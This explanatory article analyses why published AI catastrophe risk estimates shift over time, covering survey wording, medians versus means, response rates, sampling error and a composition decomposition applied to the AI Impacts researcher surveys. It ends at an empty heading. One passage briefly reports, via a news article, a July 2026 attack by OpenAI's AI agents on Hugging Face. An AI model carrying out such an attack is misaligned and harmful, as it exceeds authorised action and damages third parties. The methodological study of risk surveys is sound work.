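# Why stated AI risk estimates change over time: new evidence, news attention, changing respondents and anchoring

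## What a stated risk estimate measures and why it can change

A stated risk estimate, informally called "p(doom)", is the probability of an AI catastrophe that a person gives in a survey, a forecast or a public statement. Researchers began collecting these estimates in the late 2000s, at first from people at specialist conferences and later from thousands of AI researchers, from experienced forecasters and from the general public. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate the probability from past cases. Each estimate is therefore a judgement, which people revise for both good and bad reasons.

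The average estimate can therefore be higher today than it was some years ago for several reasons. AI systems may have given people new grounds for worry, the subject may have been in the news that month, a more worried set of people may have replied, or somebody may have changed the question. To tell these explanations apart, one first needs to know which event the estimate gives the probability of.

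### The four parts of an estimate

A complete risk estimate specifies the outcome, the period it covers (the horizon), anything it assumes will happen first (the condition) and the person or group who gave it (the respondent). Changing any of these can change the number, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

Risk estimates can differ greatly depending on the outcome being forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median expert's estimate for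 2050 was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. The 62% estimate doesn't assume a particular pace of progress, but no mix of slow and rapid progress would explain such a large difference.

Definitions of "catastrophic" vary. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts in three rounds, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use the word for harms that affect about 10% of the world's population and still allow recovery. The LEAP threshold is similar but counts deaths. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have no influence over where civilisation goes. Someone who expects disempowerment but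 not extinction will give a high number to a question that combines the two and a low one to a question about extinction alone. One questionnaire in AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) covers an outcome that need not involve any deaths, a future whose value is "drastically less than it could have been".

Estimates also depend on the time horizon. The LEAP experts' medians for the 10% catastrophe under rapid progress were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If one person's views are consistent, a longer horizon cannot lower their estimate. The horizon also affects comparisons between survey years, because "by 2100" covers a shorter period each time a survey repeats it, while "within the next 100 years" does not.

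People can easily drop the condition when they repeat a figure. If AI progress is slow, the same experts' median for 2100 is 2%, a fifth of the figure for rapid progress. Assuming for simplicity that progress is either rapid or slow, a person who accepts both figures and thinks rapid progress is 20% likely would put the overall risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If she then sees a year of impressive releases and decides that rapid progress is 50% likely, her estimate rises to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%, even though she thinks rapid progress is exactly as dangerous as before.

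Estimates also depend on who is asked. For the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among the experts and 35% among the public. Self-selected groups can differ even more. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who had chosen to attend an evening talk at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and who therefore do not represent any wider population. They asked about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, adapting the wording from the AI Impacts survey of researchers at leading AI venues. The audience's median before the talk was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers in 2023. The difference in respondents does not account for the whole gap, because the Harvard question also included the assumption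 that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and it was asked more than two years later.

Figures in public debate often lack one or more of the parts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", with no end date and no threshold. It also cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as giving a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which is only slightly more precise. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two newer figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and named no horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, provided that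 there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because the second figure depends on that condition, one person could hold both views without contradiction.

### Median and mean

A survey reduces many answers to one figure, usually the median (the middle answer when they are sorted by size) or the mean (the sum divided by the number of answers). For AI risk, the mean is much higher than the median because most people give low numbers and a minority give very high ones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from the 1,321 researchers who answered the main extinction question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

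Ten invented answers reproduce the pattern: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 80%. The middle two are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2%, and the two highest answers account for 120 of the 162 points. If the person at 40% reads something alarming and moves to 90%, the mean rises to 21.2% and the median stays at 5%. If instead only the two people at 5% move to 8%, the median rises to 8% and the mean rises only to 16.8%.

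The same survey can therefore produce one headline about a jump and another about stability, and comparing one year's mean with another year's median doesn't show whether estimates changed. Because people tend to give round numbers, the median can stay at 5% for years while many respondents grow somewhat more worried, and then jump to 10%. Some surveys also report the share of respondents at or above a threshold such as 10%, which changes only when people cross that threshold.

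### Two survey designs

A repeated cross-section puts the same question to a fresh sample each time, while a panel goes back to the same people. The AI Impacts survey is a repeated cross-section, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. LEAP is a panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a wave that repeated a question from LEAP's first wave, which ran in the summer of 2025.

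Suppose the mean estimate rises from 10% to 14% between two cross-sectional surveys. Every respondent may have moved up by four points, or nobody may have moved and a fifth of the new sample may be people who have said 30% all along (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%). Both cases produce the same two averages, but a panel can distinguish them because it records each person's earlier answer. A panel also shows individual changes that an average hides. Kestin and Soares matched 89 people's answers from before and after the talk at Harvard. The mean rose by six points, but 54 people had not moved and six had moved down.

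Panels also have weaknesses. Members drop out, and the bored or unworried may leave first. Regular questions about AI risk may lead those who stay to think about it more than they otherwise would. The members of a panel recruited in 2025 also grow older, and the panel leaves out people who joined the field later, whom a fresh sample would include.

### Rival explanations of a rise

Most people who cite a rise in risk estimates are thinking of new evidence about AI systems. A test result or an incident is evidence of danger if it is more probable when the risk is high than when it is low. Which estimates should change depends on the evidence. Signs of faster progress should raise an overall estimate, as in the step from 3.6% to 6% above, but not an estimate that already assumes rapid progress. A finding that capable systems escape their developers' control should raise both.

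News attention can change estimates even without new evidence. When a subject fills the news, examples come to mind easily, and people tend to judge an event likelier when they can easily picture it (psychologists call this the availability heuristic). People who have thought least about the subject have the most room to change their estimates. At Harvard, 60% of the 15 people with little prior knowledge raised their estimates, and none of the ten self-described experts did. An attention effect could explain this pattern, but learning could explain it equally well, because the newcomers heard an hour of argument and objections. Soares, who co-wrote the study, was also the speaker, and the second poll directly followed the event, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

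A composition effect is a change in a group's average caused by a change in who belongs to the group or who answers, and it can occur even if no one revises their estimate.

Wording can make answers logically inconsistent. Grace and colleagues gave random subsets of researchers different versions of the extinction question. The median was 5% when the cause was "future AI advances" and 10% when it was human inability to control advanced AI, even though the second is only one way the first could happen and so can't be more likely. Reports can also misdescribe the question that respondents answered. A comment under *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel, says the Forecasting Research Institute corrected a report that had presented a forecast of how many panellists would later choose a given description of AI progress as a plain probability. Anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward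 a number they have already seen, is another effect of how a question is presented.

Finally, people may become more willing to say what they already believed. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed in 2023, says that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the gravest risks and presents the statement as a remedy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google that year so that he could voice his concerns, according to ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. Published estimates may also once have been lower than private ones. A commenter under the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected to a 2017 summary by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which put the risk at between 1% and 10%, and claimed that more than 80% of specialists put it above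 10%. This claim rests on one person's private correspondence, so it illustrates how such a gap could arise but is weak evidence that one existed.

The explanations leave different traces:

| Explanation | Who moves | When | On which questions | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about AI systems | People who know the evidence, specialists early | After the result or incident, sometimes before the press has it | Those on which the evidence bears | Until contrary evidence arrives |
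| News attention | Mostly people new to the subject | During heavy coverage and shortly after | AI risk in general, including points the news did not touch | Fades with the coverage |
| Composition | Nobody | When recruitment or response rates change | Any on which old and new respondents differ | As long as the new mix does |
| Wording | Whoever gets the new version | When the questionnaire changes | The reworded question only | Reverses if the old wording returns |
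| Anchoring | People who have seen a published figure | After the figure circulates | Those that ask for a similar number; answers bunch near it | While people remember the figure |
| Willingness to speak | People with a job or reputation at stake | After peers speak out, or after leaving an employer | Named statements far more than anonymous surveys | While candour stays cheap |

Real episodes rarely match a single row. A serious incident at an AI company is both evidence and news. A researcher may learn something from it, hear a colleague's figure on the radio, shift her own estimate towards it, and then agree to let a journalist publish her estimate. The task is to estimate how much each cause contributed, and often the data will only set limits on those contributions.

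An estimate that changes for social reasons may still be better than the old one. If researchers believed the risk was 20% but said 5% out of caution, greater candour brings the published figure closer to what they believe. Someone who said 1% without having considered the question may read the arguments after a month of headlines and settle on a better-founded 8%. Conversely, an estimate can get worse when people overreact to good evidence. The reason an estimate rose therefore gives only limited information about whether it is now more accurate.

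### The surveys of 2008 and 2012/13

Polls on AI risk predate the term p(doom). In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

Participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford in July 2008 gave percentage estimates in an informal questionnaire on disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a median estimate of 10% for superintelligent AI killing at least a million people, 5% for it killing at least a billion and 5% for it causing human extinction. Only weapons built with molecular nanotechnology had as high a median for extinction. The medians for nuclear war fell much more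 steeply as the death toll grew, from 30% to 10% to 1%, which suggests that participants thought extinction was a likely result if AI caused a disaster on this scale.

Sandberg and Bostrom's report does not give the number of respondents. They left out blank answers, though they note that some blanks may have meant zero. Counting blanks as zeros could change the median a good deal. If seven people answer 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30%, the median is 5%, but adding three blanks as zeros lowers it to 2.5%. Sandberg and Bostrom also warn of biases, including the availability heuristic.

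The next survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), was more careful. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited four groups: participants of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants of two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like ability), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last column below shows the mean probability respondents gave to that worst case, not the share of respondents who expected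 it.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean for existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 18% |

The overall 18% depends heavily on who replied. The two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 responses. Weighting the four group means by the number of people invited, instead of the number who replied, gives an average of about 12%, assuming non-respondents in each group would have answered like respondents. Their answers may have differed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused with the words "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents and got three more answers. They compared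 these only on when such machines would arrive and found no sign that non-respondents expected a later date, but three answers are very weak evidence.

A chart that joined these surveys to the 2023 AI Impacts figure would rise from 5% to 18% and fall back to 5%. This could happen without anyone changing their mind, because the figures aren't comparable. The 2008 figure is a median, covers the years to 2100 and isn't conditional on superintelligent AI existing. The 2012/13 figure is a mean, has no end date and is conditional on superintelligent AI existing. The 2023 figure is a median from AI researchers in general, for extinction or severe disempowerment.

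Even the most closely matched questions in the 2012/13 and 2023 surveys don't show clearly whether estimates changed. Respondents in 2023 also divided 100% among the possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, and the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. That looks like half the 2012/13 figure if the comparison is with all four groups (18%), but like no change or a slight rise if it is with the two groups of mainly technical researchers (6% and 8%). The 2023 question also concerned more capable machines, because the AI Impacts definition requires them to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

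## Checking whether the figure rose: surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

The surveys of 2008 and 2012/13 cannot show a trend because their questions differed. The AI Impacts survey is better suited to showing one because, according to AI Impacts, its questions have stayed almost entirely the same since 2016, apart from small edits to task descriptions and the addition of new questions.

To tell whether the answers rose, readers should compare only answers to the same question, using the same statistic for each year. Looking at the whole distribution also helps, because the median alone can mislead in this series.

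### The four rounds

In 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts invited recent NeurIPS and ICML authors to take its survey. In 2023 it added four more venues, and Grace and colleagues found that authors from those venues held similar opinions to the others. AI Impacts reported the 2024 round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the 2024 figures in the table come from a summary of the results by Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site.

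| Round | Answers collected | Invited | Responses | Five-outcome question: "extremely bad" | Direct question: extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | Median 5% | Not asked |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 | Median 5%, mean 14% | Median at least 5% |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | About 20,000 authors at six venues | 2,778 | Median 5%, mean 9% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
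| 2024 | December 2024 | 19,874 addresses of authors at six venues | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | No figure in Portfolio | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

The five-outcome risk question has the same format as the one from 2012/13. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and divide 100% among five long-run effects, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The direct question, on extinction or disempowerment, does not include that assumption or a list of alternatives.

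Every respondent gets the five-outcome question, but AI Impacts gives the direct question to a random subset. In 2023 about half of respondents (1,321) answered it. Another 661 answered a version about human inability to control advanced AI, and 655 answered a version limited to the next 100 years. In 2022 only 149 people answered the direct question.

### Why the two questions need separate trend lines

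In October 2023 the same survey produced a mean of 9% on the five-outcome question and 16.2% on the direct one. That 7.2-point gap is more than three times the 2.1-point rise in the direct question's mean from 2023 to 2024. A chart that used the five-outcome question for 2022 and 2023 and the direct question for 2024 would show 14%, 9% and 18.3%, and researchers' estimates would appear to have doubled in little more than a year.

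The share of respondents who give at least a 10% chance is just as easy to misuse. Portfolio reports a share of 51% for 2024. For 2023, Grace and colleagues report four shares:

- 38% on the five-outcome question
- 41% on the version limited to 100 years
- 47% on the direct question
- 51% on the version about inability to control AI

The 51% for 2024 combines all three extinction questions, so it can't validly be compared with the lowest of these figures, which would show a rise of 13 points, or with the highest, which would show no change. The comparison with 47% is more tempting but invalid for the same reason.

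A fair comparison weights each of the three 2023 extinction shares by the number of people who answered that version, which gives (1,321 × 47% + 661 × 51% + 655 × 41%) / 2,637, or about 46.5%. The combined share rose from about 46.5% to 51%, assuming that AI Impacts used the same versions in similar proportions in 2024. The proportions matter little, because the 2023 figure would be 46.3% if each version had gone to a third of respondents.

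In the 2023 paper, Grace and colleagues describe the shares in one passage as people who gave a "greater than 10%" chance and elsewhere as people who gave at least 10%. "At least" must be right, because on the version about inability to control AI, the median was 10% and the share was 51%. If 51% of people had answered above 10%, the median would also have been above 10%.

Even a question with the same answer options may not belong in the series. Grace and colleagues cite a survey that another team ran in 2019 among researchers who had published at the same two conferences, using the same five outcomes. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%. Adding this result to the AI Impacts series would show a drop from 5% to 2% after 2016 and a recovery by 2022. Researchers may have been less worried in 2019, but the other team's invitation or the questions that came before this one could also have lowered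 the median. A single survey isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

It is also safer to take the figures for both years from one analysis. Grace and colleagues mention in their January 2024 preprint that changes in code and data cleaning had slightly shifted a forecast from the 2022 survey since it was first published. That shift was too small to matter, but similar changes could account for a difference of two or three points in a risk estimate.

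### The five-outcome question: a steady median and a falling mean

The median probability that surveyed AI researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. On that evidence alone, researchers' views of the worst case did not change over seven years of rapid progress in AI.

Between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median did not reflect these drops. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%, so the middle answer was at least 5% but below 10%. The median will stay in that range as long as more than half of respondents give at least 5% and fewer than half give at least 10%.

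In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an estimate of 10% or more, so the median was close to rising from 5% to 10%. If that share had grown by slightly more than two points, newspapers could have reported that researchers' risk estimates had doubled since 2016. Instead the share fell by ten points, to 38%, and the median stayed at 5%.

The mean probability of the worst outcome can fall without researchers becoming more optimistic. Grace and colleagues report that the mean probability of extreme outcomes, good and bad together, fell slightly between the two surveys, as respondents shifted some probability to milder outcomes. Between 2016 and 2022, by contrast, the median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5%. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers had become somewhat less optimistic, a change that a chart of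 the risk figure alone would not show.

The share of respondents giving an answer of 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in October 2023, although ChatGPT was launched and two widely publicised open letters about AI safety appeared between the surveys. This fall is hard to explain if fast progress or heavy publicity reliably raises estimates. The 2022 figure is less reliable because only 559 of that year's 738 respondents answered the question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. But missing answers are unlikely to account for the whole fall. For the 2022 share to have been 38%, only about 7% of the 179 respondents who didn't answer could have given a figure of 10% or more, compared with 48% of those who did.

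### The direct question: a doubled median and a slightly higher mean

The median answer to the direct question rose from 5% in October 2023 to 10% in December 2024, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Respondents' habit of giving round numbers explains most of this puzzle. If few of them say 7% or 8%, the median jumps straight from 5% to 10% when the middle answer shifts from one group to the other.

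In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, 48 answer 10% or more, and the next highest answers are all 5%. Respondents then switch from 5% to 10% one at a time, while everyone else repeats their earlier answer.

| Respondents at 10% or more | 50th answer | 51st answer | Median | Change in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| 49 | 5% | 5% | 5% | +0.05 points |
| 50 | 5% | 10% | 7.5% | +0.10 points |
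| 51 | 10% | 10% | 10% | +0.15 points |

Three people out of 100 have changed their answers, each by five points. The median has doubled, but the mean has risen by only 0.15 points, which would not show after rounding.

The real answers do seem to bunch in this way. When AI Impacts examined whether people dropping out could have distorted the 2023 results, it noted that the 45th percentile of answers to the extinction questions was still 5%, the same as the median. For December 2024, Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives 1%, 10% and 25% as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. We would expect such figures if many people choose from a short list of familiar numbers, although a full count of the answers would be stronger evidence. The 2023 survey also contains an example of the jump. The share of answers at 10% or more was only four percentage points higher on the version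 about inability to control AI than on the direct question, but the median was twice as high.

In 2023, 47% of respondents to the direct question answered 10% or more, so the median would have reached 10% if slightly more than three in every 100 had moved up to that level. The 2024 median was 10%, which means that at least half of the answers were 10% or higher and that the share rose by at least about three points. It may have risen by more, and the increase of about 4.5 points in the combined share is a reasonable guide to how much.

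Round numbers don't explain the whole rise, however. In the worked example the mean rose by 0.15 points, and in the survey it rose by 2.1 points, 14 times as much. For 100 respondents, a rise of 2.1 points in the mean requires their answers to add up to 210 points more than before. The same rise could come from a broad shift in opinion, such as 42 people each going up by five points, or from a few people changing their answers a lot, such as three going from 5% to 75%.

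The mean is so sensitive to a handful of people because the answers are extremely spread out. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares AI models' answers with those of the 1,321 researchers from 2023. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 points. So at least one respondent in 20 answered 70% or more, and this group contributed at least 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. The lower half of respondents, who all answered 5% or less, contributed at most 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points.

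For this reason, the share of respondents above a fixed threshold is often the most useful figure for judging change. It gives every respondent equal weight and doesn't jump when the midpoint crosses a gap between answers. A second threshold helps show where in the distribution the change occurred. Portfolio gives one for 2024, when 26% of respondents to the three extinction questions put the probability at 25% or more. A matching figure for 2023 would show whether the increase extended to these higher estimates or was limited to people moving from 5% to 10%.

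### Whether chance could explain the changes

Each survey reaches only some of the researchers who could have answered, so two surveys would give slightly different results even if nobody's opinion had changed. In the results sections of their paper, Grace and colleagues test for this when they compare expected arrival dates of high-level machine intelligence, but not when they compare answers about risk. Portfolio mentions no test for 2024 either.

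The published numbers allow a rough check of whether the figure rose. A figure's standard error measures how far it typically falls from the true value through sampling chance. For a share *p* among *n* respondents it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and for a mean it is the standard deviation divided by √*n*. The standard error of the difference between two surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If nothing has changed, the difference will be more than about twice this standard error only one time in 20.

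The standard error of the fall in the five-outcome question is √(0.48 × 0.52/559 + 0.38 × 0.62/2,704), or 2.3 points. The fall was ten points, which is more than four standard errors. The table uses the same method for the other comparisons. The table's figures are based on two assumptions: that about 745 people, half of the 1,489 who answered an extinction question in 2024, got the direct version, and that the spread of the answers was the same as in 2023.

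| Comparison | Earlier | Later | Change | Standard error | Change ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome question, share at 10% or more, 2022 to 2023 | 48% | 38% | −10 points | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Three extinction questions combined, share at 10% or more, 2023 to 2024 | 46.5% | 51% | +4.5 points | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Direct question, mean, 2023 to 2024 | 16.2% | 18.3% | +2.1 points | 1.1 | 2.0 |
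| Direct question, share at 10% or more, 2023 to 2024 | 47% | At least 50% | At least +3 points | 2.3 | At least 1.3 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the fall between 2022 and 2023, or the rise in the combined share between 2023 and 2024, even allowing for rounding in the published percentages. The change in the mean of the direct question is barely significant by the usual threshold, and would not be if the 2024 answers were slightly more spread out. The minimum rise in the direct question's share could easily be chance. The direct question, which produced the famous doubling of the median, therefore gives only weak evidence of a rise by itself. Combining all three versions of the question gives better evidence.

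These calculations treat the respondents as a random draw from the same population each time, so they do not account for a systematic change in who replies. Such a change is a real possibility, since 15% of the people contacted took part in 2023 and about 10% in 2024.

Only 149 people answered the direct question in 2022, so a share near 50% has a standard error of about four points, and a difference of eight points from the 2023 share could be chance. The only usable comparison for this question is therefore from 2023 to 2024.

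That makes the starting year important. On the five-outcome question, the figure was lower in 2023 than in 2022. If the direct question had been equally low in 2023, part of the increase by December 2024 would be a return to the earlier level. In the 2024 answers to the five-outcome question, a share near 48% would suggest that researchers had returned to their 2022 views, and a share well above that would be much better evidence of a lasting increase.

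### Answers from 2024, published in 2026

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio and *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. The 21-month delay was unusually long; the preprint on the 2023 survey appeared about three months after the last response. It was also unplanned. AlexChalk (2025) asked for survey results newer than those of 2023 in an online forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon", but they took more than another year to appear.

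When the figures came out, AI risk was in the news almost daily. SMARTmania cites the survey in an article that also covers a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the company Hugging Face, the resignation of the researcher Jacob Coxon, and Dario Amodei's call on 12 September for slower AI development. The 10% median can't be a response to these events, because the researchers had answered the survey more than a year and a half before the first of them. Whatever raised the figure after the 2023 survey had to happen between October 2023 and December 2024.

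Portfolio draws the more defensible conclusion from the same dates that researchers' concern predates the current wave of news, so the news can't have caused it. This holds for the level of concern in 2024, but it doesn't show whether the same researchers would give higher numbers now.

Charting results by publication date can also make a change appear later than it happened. The journal version of the 2023 results, with a median of 5%, appeared in October 2025, and the 2024 results, with a median of 10%, followed in September 2026. On such a chart, the median appears to double in 11 months, during which AI agents attacked a company and well-known researchers resigned. But respondents to both surveys answered before 2025, so those events could not have affected their answers.

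AI Impacts' list of its surveys ends with the 2024 round, and newer polls can't simply take its place. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and that 9.7% of them expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity. This figure isn't directly comparable with the similar mean of 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The Cybernews figure is the proportion of people who chose one answer, about ten of the 103, while the AI Impacts figure is an average of probabilities. A researcher who thinks a good outcome is 60% likely and an extremely bad one 30% likely would probably choose a positive answer in the Cybernews poll and not be counted in the 9.7%, but would raise the mean in the AI Impacts survey.

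## Checking who answered: growth and selection in the surveyed groups

Sampling chance is unlikely to explain the rise in AI researchers' risk estimates between 2023 and 2024, but the calculation behind this conclusion assumed that the same kinds of people replied both times. Demographers have a standard way to separate a change in who replies from a change in opinion, which needs only the size and average estimate of each group of respondents.

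### How to split a change in an average

The Kitagawa decomposition, which the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955, starts by dividing the respondents into groups, for example by how much they have thought about AI risk. The overall mean is the average of the group means, weighted by each group's share of the respondents. The overall mean can therefore change because the shares change (composition) or because the groups' own means change (within-group change).

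For each group, let w₁ and w₂ be its share of respondents in the earlier and later survey, and m₁ and m₂ its mean answer. With Σ standing for a sum over all groups, the formula is:

Change in overall mean = Σ (w₂ − w₁) × (m₁ + m₂)/2 + Σ (m₂ − m₁) × (w₁ + w₂)/2

The first sum is the composition effect, and the second is the within-group change. In an invented example, one group makes up 80% of respondents and has an average estimate of 10%, while the other 20% average 30%. In the next survey, the groups make up 60% and 40% of respondents, and their average estimates are 11% and 31%.

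| Group | Share | Mean | Composition | Within-group change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less worried | 80% → 60% | 10% → 11% | −0.2 × 10.5 = −2.1 | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 |
| More worried | 20% → 40% | 30% → 31% | 0.2 × 30.5 = 6.1 | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Everyone | 100% | 14% → 19% | 4.0 points | 1.0 point |

The mean has risen by five points. Four of them come from the change in who answered, and only one comes from changed opinion.

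The Kitagawa formula uses the midpoint between the two surveys because the result could otherwise depend on which survey is the baseline. Suppose the shares shift as before, but the less worried group stays at 10% while the more worried group rises from 30% to 40%. The overall mean then rises by eight points, from 14% to 22%. The composition effect is four points using the earlier group means and six using the later ones. The formula gives five, which leaves three points for changed opinion.

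The method also works for the share of respondents above a threshold, because a share is the mean of a list of ones and zeros. It doesn't work for medians, so it can't break down the rise in the median from 5% to 10% in the AI Impacts survey.

The result also depends on how respondents are grouped. If the sample changes in a way that the groups don't capture, the formula counts the effect as changed opinion. The opposite error happens when people can move between groups. A researcher who has barely thought about AI risk might say 5%, read about it for a year and then say 20%. She has changed her mind, but if respondents are grouped by how much they have thought about the subject, the formula attributes much of her change to composition because she has moved to another group. Grouping people by characteristics that their opinions can't alter, such as where they took their first degree, avoids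 this problem.

### More venues and fewer replies

AI Impacts changed its sample most visibly between 2022 and 2023, when it added four venues to the original two and wrote to every author it could reach instead of a random half. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at one of the two original conferences, and the other 42% qualified only through the added venues.

Grace and colleagues conclude that the two sets of authors held similar opinions. They base this on when respondents expected AI to reach various milestones, not on answers about risk. The two sets' forecasts differed by about three months for high-level machine intelligence and by about six years for the automation of all occupations.

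The new venues may have contributed to the fall in risk estimates, but the published figures make it unlikely that they explain all of it. On the five-outcome question, the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. If authors from the original conferences had stayed at 48%, the newcomers' share would have to be (38 − 0.58 × 48)/0.42, or about 24%. By the same calculation, the newcomers' mean would have to be about 2% to account for the fall in the overall mean from 14% to 9%. Gaps that large would be surprising because the two groups agree closely on when AI will reach most milestones.

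A change in venues can't explain the rise from 2023 to 2024, because both surveys used the same six. The response rate did fall, from 15% to 10%.

A drop of that size could produce the whole rise. Imagine that 15 of 100 researchers reply in 2023, and only ten of those 15 reply in 2024. Suppose that 51% of the ten who keep replying give at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, while only 37.5% of the five who stop do so. The share is then (10 × 51% + 5 × 37.5%)/15 = 46.5% in 2023 and 51% in 2024, the same as in the real surveys for the three extinction questions combined. In this example the share rises without anyone changing their mind, because the people who stopped replying were moderately less worried than those who continued.

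AI Impacts also left 23% of the 2024 replies out of its analysis because, according to Portfolio, it had invited those people by mistake. The exclusions Grace and colleagues describe for 2023 concern invalid answers, such as probabilities above 100%. If a similar number of people were invited by mistake in 2023 and kept in the sample, the two samples differ in another way. Any effect on the trend would depend on how those people answered.

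Other questions in the survey provide a partial check. If a more worried group had replied in 2024, answers to related questions should have shifted too.

| Answer | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Would be most optimistic if AI progress were slower | 35% | 34% |
| of these, "much slower" | 5% | 9% |
| Would be most optimistic if AI progress were faster | 39% | 34% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 70% | 72% |
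| Substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information | 86% | 83% |
| Substantial or extreme concern about AI manipulating public opinion | 79% | 77% |

Most of these figures hardly moved, which counts against a broad shift towards worried respondents. But the group that wants much slower progress nearly doubled, as one would expect if a few very worried people had joined the sample or some existing respondents had become much more worried. The figures on false information and manipulation are weaker evidence than the others, because people who worry mainly about extinction may care less about these problems.

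Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This does not show a rise from the earlier 34%, because favouring a slowdown is different from saying which pace would make one most optimistic, and the new survey may have reached different researchers.

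### Did worried researchers reply more often?

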